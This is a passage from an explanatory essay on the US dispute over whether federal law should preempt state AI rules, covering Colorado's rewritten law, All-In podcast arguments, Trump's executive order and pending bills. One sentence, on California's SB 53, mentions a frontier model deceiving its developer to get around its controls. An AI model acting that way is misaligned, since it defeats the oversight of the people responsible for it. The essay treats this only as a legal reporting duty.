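The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It drops the annual impact assessments and the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Sacks's mortgage applicant would instead learn that software was involved in the decision. If the lender turned the applicant down, it would have 30 days to explain the software's role in plain language. The applicant could correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a person to reconsider the case. A lender that already sends the rejection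 notice required by federal credit law need not send a second one if the first contains the same information.

Developers can still be liable. If a lender's decision breaks Colorado's existing discrimination law, a court can divide the blame between the lender and the software's developer, but the developer is responsible only if the lender used the product as intended and the product materially influenced the decision. Sacks had objected on the podcast to holding the toolmaker liable as well as the business that discriminates, and this part of his complaint applies to the new law too. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that xAI's lawsuit, then pending, might delay the new law.

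Supporters and opponents of the moratorium can both cite this history. Colorado corrected its own law with bipartisan support before it bound anyone, which suggests that states can learn from their mistakes without a moratorium. But companies spent two years preparing for rules that never took effect. The federal government was also pushing hard for preemption by the end, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) counted that push among the signs of concern about overregulation that led to the rewrite.

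### Punishing harm and preventing it

Friedberg objected to more than these two statutes. He said state legislators were writing laws about oversight when they should be writing laws about harm. He wanted rules like "If your AI kills someone, you are going to jail," and he thought existing civil and criminal law already covered most of the dangers. Sacks agreed that cyberattacks and discrimination were illegal with or without AI. Calacanis added that nobody holds Verizon responsible when bank robbers use its phones.

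Friedberg's rule has several advantages. Laws against fraud or assault don't need rewriting for each new tool, and they place no burden on companies that harm nobody. Legislators also don't have to guess which technology will be dangerous. A state could even have kept the rule under the House version of the moratorium, which exempted provisions carrying criminal penalties.

Liability after the fact has limits, however. A company with $5 million in revenue can't pay for $1 billion in damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent a disaster of that size. Punishment also depends on somebody noticing the harm and tracing it to its cause. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked the applications, let alone that it was biased, so a ban on discrimination does little to help them without some disclosure. Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation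 to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* made this case for the 2026 law, saying that people denied a job or housing "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision". The argument is weaker for mortgages, because federal law already requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal.

The California legislature gave a similar reason for SB 53, describing prompt incident reports in its findings as a way for the authorities to learn of emerging dangers and respond to them. Officials may not do anything useful with the reports, and a disclosure law can produce many documents that nobody reads. But Friedberg was wrong to say that these laws gave the government power to approve products, since neither SB 53 nor SB 24-205 did so. Most developers would also find a quarterly summary less burdensome than the risk of jail.

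### The lesson from car emissions

Palihapitiya called for "a complete moratorium" while the federal government worked out one set of rules. He doubted that anyone in a state capital had the intellect to do as well as Washington or Sacks. He cited the car industry as a warning, because California has its own emissions standards. He said two sets of rules had left most carmakers breaking even at best or losing huge amounts of money, and that 50 sets would hurt AI far more.

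Carmakers' profits do not fit this account. General Motors earned about $10 billion in 2023, and Toyota made a record profit of nearly 5 trillion yen in the year to March 2024, both while selling cars under California's rules. Palihapitiya's case would have been stronger if he had limited it to electric cars, which California requires carmakers to sell in growing numbers. Ford's electric division lost $4.7 billion in 2023, though California was only one reason Ford had invested so heavily in it.

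The standards do raise the price of a car. When California adopted a major package of these standards in 2012, its Air Resources Board predicted that they would add about $1,900 to the price of a new car by 2025 and save the owner about $6,000 in fuel over the car's life. The board was assessing its own rules, so its forecast may be too favourable, but even an error of several thousand dollars would not make the standards a threat to the industry's survival.

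Palihapitiya had left the recording by the time Calacanis replied. Calacanis said he had supported the California standards because the smog in Los Angeles had been insufferable and was shortening people's lives. He conceded that the rules cost money but said they had removed 70 percent of the pollution and made California a great place to live. He gave no source for the figure, and federal standards and controls on factories also helped to clean the air. Still, he was right to bring up the benefits of the state's rules, because Palihapitiya's comparison had counted only their costs.

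Sacks answered that California's market is so large that its rules end up applying everywhere, since carmakers can't build different models for different states. "They did, though," Calacanis replied. He was right. For years manufacturers sold one version of some cars in California and another in the rest of the country. Sacks then asked whether Calacanis wanted a different AI model for every state, which is a better question because AI models are expensive to train.

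National limits on car emissions have applied since the 1968 model year, although Sacks said there had been no federal standard. The Clean Air Act generally forbids states to set their own emission standards for new cars. California had begun regulating before the federal government did, so Congress let it apply for a waiver, which the Environmental Protection Agency must grant unless the state fails certain tests. Since 1977 other states have been allowed to adopt California's standards, but only if they copy them exactly, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules. Congress could do something similar for AI by setting a national standard and permitting one alternative, but nobody on the show considered this.

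In June 2025 Trump signed resolutions cancelling the waivers for three of California's vehicle rules, and California sued the same day. Sacks said the federal government should now override state AI rules too, as Trump had suggested in a speech in July. But federal car standards remained in place after the waivers were cancelled, and there were none for AI.

### One national market

Sacks's last argument relied on the Constitution's commerce clause, which gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states. He said the clause exists to create "a seamless national market economy". In his view, an American startup that wins its home market is most of the way to winning the world market, while a Dutch or French startup must start again with new rules in each of some 30 countries.

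This is a sound reason for Congress to act, and nobody on the show doubted that Congress could preempt state AI laws. The Supreme Court has long held that the clause also restricts the states to some extent even when Congress has not acted, mainly by stopping a state from favouring its own businesses over those of other states.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court considered how far this goes. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small crates. Almost all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so the producers argued that Californians were in effect regulating farms in Iowa. This is close to Sacks's complaint about cars and AI. All nine justices agreed that a state law that treats local and outside firms alike is not invalid simply because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere. The Court also voted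 five to four against letting the producers pursue a claim that the law's burden on trade clearly outweighed its benefits.

SB 53 applies equally to a developer in San Francisco and one in Seattle, so after *Ross* a company would find it hard to defeat the law on this ground alone. It might still be possible, because six justices thought courts could still weigh a law's burdens against its benefits in some cases, and a developer that proved it needed a separate model for each state would have better evidence than the pork producers did. Otherwise, Congress has to decide how uniform the national market should be.

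The comparison with Europe supports Sacks's argument less than it first appears to. American internet companies grew while consumer law, sales tax and much else already varied by state, and they also had a common language and plenty of venture capital. Earlier in the episode, Sacks had said that 50 state regimes might be worse than the European Union's approach, because the EU had at least tried to harmonise its rules. The EU's AI Act does give 27 countries a single law, though national authorities do much of the enforcement. But a single law can still be burdensome. The AI Act is much more demanding than SB 53, and Goodwin noted that EU bodies agreed in May 2026 to delay parts of it.

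### Calacanis's challenge

Calacanis disliked the Colorado law but would not endorse preemption. He said he had moved to Texas partly for its freedoms and liked being able to choose a state whose laws suited him. He also thought presidents of both parties had gathered too much power. He told Sacks, "I remain torn," and left it to him to come up with something good.

He ended by saying he couldn't name anything bad that AI might do that existing laws didn't cover, and he challenged listeners to email him if they could.

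Congress had filled one gap in the law less than five months earlier. Sharing a fake sexual image of a real person became a federal crime only in May 2025, when Trump signed the Take It Down Act. Before that, a victim's protection depended on which state's law applied. Tennessee's ELVIS Act had filled another gap. SB 53 addresses a third, which Friedberg's approach handles worst. A developer must tell the state if a frontier model deceives the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. At that point nobody has been hurt and there may be no crime to prosecute, so without a reporting rule the company could keep the incident to itself.

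## From the July 2025 summit to the executive order and after

On 23 July 2025, three weeks after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, Trump called for a single federal standard on AI at "Winning the AI Race", an event *All-In* co-hosted at the Andrew Mellon Auditorium in Washington. *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) identifies the other host as Hill and Valley, a coalition of legislators and technology investors. Sacks, who had helped produce the AI Action Plan that the White House released that day, appeared on stage with his three co-hosts.

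Friedberg did much of the organising. In the hosts' recap a week later, which Speak transcribed as *Trump AI Speech & Action Plan, DC Summit Recap, Hot GDP Print*, Calacanis said Friedberg had put the event together in ten days. Friedberg said he had turned away several chief executives who wanted to speak, and that the event was meant to counter the idea that AI is "just here to destroy jobs".

Trump told the audience that the country needed "one common-sense federal standard that supersedes all states", Spokane Public Radio reported in *Trump says fewer regulations needed to win the AI race* (2025). Only Congress could pass such a standard. The Action Plan instead called on federal agencies not to fund states with burdensome AI rules, according to PBS's *Watch live*, though it added that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. When Sacks summed up the speech on the podcast,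 he listed innovation, infrastructure, exports, American workers, "woke AI" and the misuse of technology, but left out the federal standard, which became the most disputed part of the programme.

### The November episode and competition with China

On 7 November, the hosts made preemption part of the contest with China. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had told the *Financial Times* that China was going to win the AI race, and the show notes from All-In (2025) list a segment on "the need for a federal framework on AI" after his remark. Calacanis said that Huang blamed state regulation and the cost of electricity in the United States, while China was making power cheap for its AI companies. Nvidia later issued a milder statement in which Huang described China as "nanoseconds behind".

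Palihapitiya said the country was running "with one hand tied behind our back", according to a transcript from the transcription service Cockatoo. As evidence, he said that Cursor, an American coding tool, had replaced Anthropic's model with an open Chinese one. He wanted only a federal framework, arguing that state legislators did not understand AI and Sacks did.

State regulation can't explain Cursor's choice, because neither SB 53 nor Colorado's law had taken effect yet. A company might prefer a Chinese model because it is cheap and anyone can download and modify it. China also regulates AI heavily. Since August 2023, companies offering many kinds of generative AI to the public there have had to register them and pass a security assessment. Palihapitiya could reply that China at least has a single national set of rules, which supports a federal standard but not the view that any regulation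 would lose the race.

Sacks spent more time on Republicans than on China. Some of them had linked a federal framework to a bailout, after an OpenAI executive suggested that the government might guarantee the company's borrowing. Sacks thought they were confusing two separate questions. He warned Republican governors that they would not write the rules, since a quarter of state AI bills came from California, New York, Colorado and Illinois. Those four states have about 23 percent of the US population, so a quarter of the bills is roughly their share. He also repeated a stronger argument from October, that California's rules end up applying everywhere, and again warned of "woke AI".

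Calacanis asked whether there was any good case for giving states a say in how their communities use AI. Sacks answered that there were "definitely areas where you don't preempt", but repeated his October complaint about 50 separate reporting regimes. He conceded that the constitutional arguments could go "either way", although he believed in the commerce-clause argument. This position was more limited than the moratorium he had supported in the spring.

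Their guest, the investor Brad Gerstner, was worried about public opinion. He said that Republican members of Congress had told him they were afraid even to mention AI because their ratings fell when they did. Sacks blamed groups funded by Moskovitz and two other technology billionaires, Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, for spreading the fear. Gerstner had also mentioned rising electricity bills, which voters can notice without those groups.

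### The defence bill

Republican leaders in the House were by then looking for another bill to which they could attach preemption. In mid-November the majority leader, Steve Scalise, said they were considering the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than 60 years, so legislators often add measures that might fail alone. The Byrd rule does not apply to the defence bill, but the bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have had to accept the addition.

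Trump backed the idea on 18 November in a post quoted by Fox News' *Trump aims to reshape global economy with historic new tariffs*. "We MUST have one Federal Standard", he wrote, complaining that states were trying to embed "DEI ideology" in AI models. He asked Congress to put the standard in the defence bill or pass it as a separate bill.

The opposition was much the same as in June. Thirty-six state attorneys general from both parties wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the plan. Sanders of Arkansas urged Congress to drop it, and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called it a subsidy to large technology companies. On 2 December Scalise said the defence bill was not the best place for preemption and that Republicans would look for another place for it. The final defence bill did not include preemption.

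### What Trump ordered

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The text, printed in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens with three complaints that *All-In* listeners had already heard from Sacks: 50 regimes are hard on startups, Colorado's law might force models to give false answers, and some states regulate beyond their borders. Until Congress set a national standard, the administration would use the means it already had:

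- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- **Broadband money.** The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to BEAD funds left over after paying for internet networks, as far as federal law allowed.
- **Other grants.** Agencies would consider giving discretionary grants only to states that had no conflicting AI law or that agreed not to enforce it while they received the money.
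- **Federal agencies.** The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting standard for AI models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when federal law against deceptive practices overrides a state law that makes a model alter truthful answers.

The broadband condition resembled Cruz's June proposal, but Cruz had offered states new money, while Trump threatened to withhold money they already hoped to receive. This was the roughly $21 billion that the administration estimated it had saved by making states choose cheaper ways to connect homes.

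The order also told Sacks and Kratsios to draft a law for Congress. Their draft could not propose to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on most matters concerning data centres, or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions applied only to the draft law. They did not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one as onerous. At the signing Sacks said the administration would not push back on laws protecting children, but this was a political promise that a later official could drop without amending the order.

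### Why an order cannot cancel a state law

The Constitution makes itself, federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law. An executive order is an instruction to the federal government, and it can override a state law only if the president is using a power that the Constitution or Congress has given him. The Supreme Court applied the same principle in 1952, when it ruled that President Truman could not order the seizure of most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from one of those sources.

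The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a particular law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. The Supreme Court's decision on California's pork law makes the commerce-clause argument difficult. A federal agency can preempt state law only within the powers Congress has delegated to it, and Congress had passed no general AI statute. The funding conditions face a similar problem. Congress can attach conditions to money if it states them clearly, but the 2021 law that created BEAD did not require states to give up their AI laws.

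Within days of the signing, Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, saw the order as an attempt to get around Congress on weak legal theories.

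Even so, an order with a weak legal basis can influence legislators. A small state considering an AI bill might drop it to avoid a lawsuit or the loss of broadband money, and then no court would rule on whether the threat was lawful. But about a week after the order, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's frontier AI bill, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The two largest Democratic states now had similar laws, though New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

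### Republican objections and Sacks's replies

Shortly before the signing, DeSantis wrote that an executive order could not preempt state legislation. Congress could, he said, but it had offered no coherent rules of its own and had only sought a ten-year block on state laws, which he called an "AI amnesty". Governor Spencer Cox of Utah, another Republican, wanted states to keep the power to protect children and families. An episode of Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* recorded soon after the order discussed the dispute as a split between Silicon Valley Republicans and populists in Trump's movement.

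Sacks replied in a long post on X that preemption was neither an amnesty nor a moratorium. He saw it as a question of jurisdiction. A company might develop a model in one state, train it in a second, run it in a third and deliver it over a national network, so he thought AI was plainly interstate commerce. He then took up four worries, which he called the "4 C's":

- *Child safety.* General state laws, such as those against online predators, would stay in force.
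- *Communities.* No town would have to accept a data centre it did not want.
- *Creators.* Copyright was already federal law, and courts were deciding how it applied to AI.
- *Censorship.* The main threat came from Democratic states, and only the federal government could stop them.

His answer on data centres was the strongest, because the order's exemptions largely supported it. On child safety, keeping general laws would not necessarily save a law written for chatbots, such as California's October law on companion chatbots. The answer on creators repeated Palihapitiya's mistake from July, since copyright does not protect a singer's voice. None of the four answers addressed DeSantis's main complaint, the lack of federal rules.

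### The dispute over Sacks's investments

The order gave Sacks, as special adviser for AI and crypto, a central role in its enforcement. The task force had to consult the special adviser about which laws to challenge. The Commerce Department had to do the same when drawing up its list, as did agencies when reviewing their grants and the heads of the two commissions. On 30 November, eleven days before the order, *The New York Times* had published a long investigation of Sacks's finances.

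The *Times* counted 708 technology investments that Sacks held directly or through Craft Ventures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Government filings classed most of those companies as software or hardware businesses, although they advertised themselves as AI companies or sold AI services. Federal officials generally may not work on matters that affect their own finances, but Sacks had received two ethics waivers, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. The newspaper also reported that *All-In* had asked sponsors of the July summit for $1 million each, and that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had stepped in to prevent the podcast from being the event's only host.

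Sacks called the article a "nothing burger". He said the reporters had spent months making accusations, had seen him disprove them in detail, and had then published anecdotes that did not support the headline. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules and sold the investments the government told him to sell, and that the podcast had lost money on the summit.

The article's main examples concerned chip exports, cryptocurrency and the podcast's business. Preemption raises the same conflict of interest, because many of the companies in his portfolio could save money if states regulated AI less. The waivers legally allowed him to work on AI policy, but they didn't remove the conflict, and his audience had good reason to want to know about it. The conflict doesn't show that his arguments were wrong, however, and he had held similar views on regulation for years.

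### Davos and the 60 votes

In January 2026 the show's feed carried a session from the World Economic Forum in Davos at which Kratsios presented the administration's AI plan. Spoken Goods' *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg*, a machine-made summary, records the familiar argument that more than 1,200 state bills would hurt young companies most, along with a concession that preemption would need 60 Senate votes and that states would keep control of some subjects.

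Republicans therefore needed at least seven votes from the Democratic caucus. The concession undercut one of Sacks's November arguments, that Republicans should use their majority to "let Donald Trump write these rules". Outside reconciliation that majority was too small, so Democrats would have to help write the rules, and they had little reason to give up state protections without getting federal ones in return.

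### From the White House framework to the FRONTIER Act

The law that Trump had asked Sacks and Kratsios to draft appeared on 20 March 2026 as a set of recommendations, which would have no effect unless Congress acted on them. A speaker on Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law podcast, described the document as three sparse pages that combined "very broad preemption" with very little federal policy. By June the White House was negotiating a trade with Congress in which Democrats and other sceptics would accept limits on some state laws in return for support for a children's online safety bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reported that there was still no text, and on the same day a coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI.

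Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had meanwhile released their own draft on 4 June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) described a 269-page bill, the Great American AI Act, that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Unlike the moratorium, it would have replaced state duties with federal ones. Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats still opposed it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

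The same two representatives are behind the FRONTIER Act, which had become the leading bill by late November. As Broadband Breakfast described it, the bill would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers to disclose risks, hire outside auditors or report incidents. States could still apply their general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. Such a bill would block copies of SB 53, though it could be argued from the word "new" that SB 53 itself would survive. States could still require lenders to explain decisions made with software. This division is close to the one Calacanis and Palihapitiya nearly reached when they discussed driverless cars in July 2025, and it addresses Friedberg's objection to state rules on building models.

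Some of the administration's supporters also distinguish between kinds of AI rules, but they divide them differently. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, would separate child-safety and transparency rules from what it calls "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

### The agencies and the courts

The order produced less than Trump had asked for. The Justice Department set up its task force, but Colorado replaced its law before a court could rule on the department's challenge. The FTC was due to publish its statement by 11 March, but its two commissioners did not vote to seek comments on a proposed version until 1 July. Under that version, federal law would override a statute like Colorado's 2024 act, which the state had repealed seven weeks before the vote, "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

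EPIC answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The proposal is weak even under the commission's general theory, because a company can comply with both federal and state law unless the state requires it to deceive someone, which Colorado's act did not do. As of late November, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling on whether federal law overrides a state AI law.

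### Sacks after the White House

Sacks now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advises on policy but does not run it. In September he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the same month he told the two companies to slow down voluntarily if they were worried. He objected to their asking for an antitrust exemption or for a government approval process that would replace product liability, and argued that liability and market pressure already disciplined them.

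Sacks's emphasis on product liability fits his long-standing opposition to licensing. It fits less well with his complaints about the patchwork of state laws, because most American product liability law is state law. A developer that relies on liability law to decide what is safe must answer to courts in all 50 states, which have different rules on defects and damages. Sacks could distinguish general liability rules, which apply to every industry, from statutes aimed at AI. But on the podcast in October 2025, he also objected to Colorado holding developers responsible for discrimination by their customers. By September 2026, he was putting much more weight on liability.

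### Preemption after the midterm elections

The industry spent heavily on preemption during the 2026 campaign. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reported that OpenAI's president was helping to fund a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums) that campaigned for preemption. Meanwhile, OpenAI's chief strategist was describing the company's work in state legislatures as "reverse federalism".

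Smith (2026) reports in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but thought a federal standard had become possible. In an explanation of the FRONTIER Act published on 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal rules would displace only weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in force.

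A floor would guarantee some protection in states that have no AI law. It would do little to address Sacks's complaint about 50 agencies with different deadlines, since each state could still set a stricter one. Someone would also have to decide which law is stronger when, for example, one requires faster reports and the other more detailed ones. Trump's order called for the opposite, a light national standard that states could not exceed. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed neither version. Any bill that Democrats pass in 2027 will still need Republican votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.
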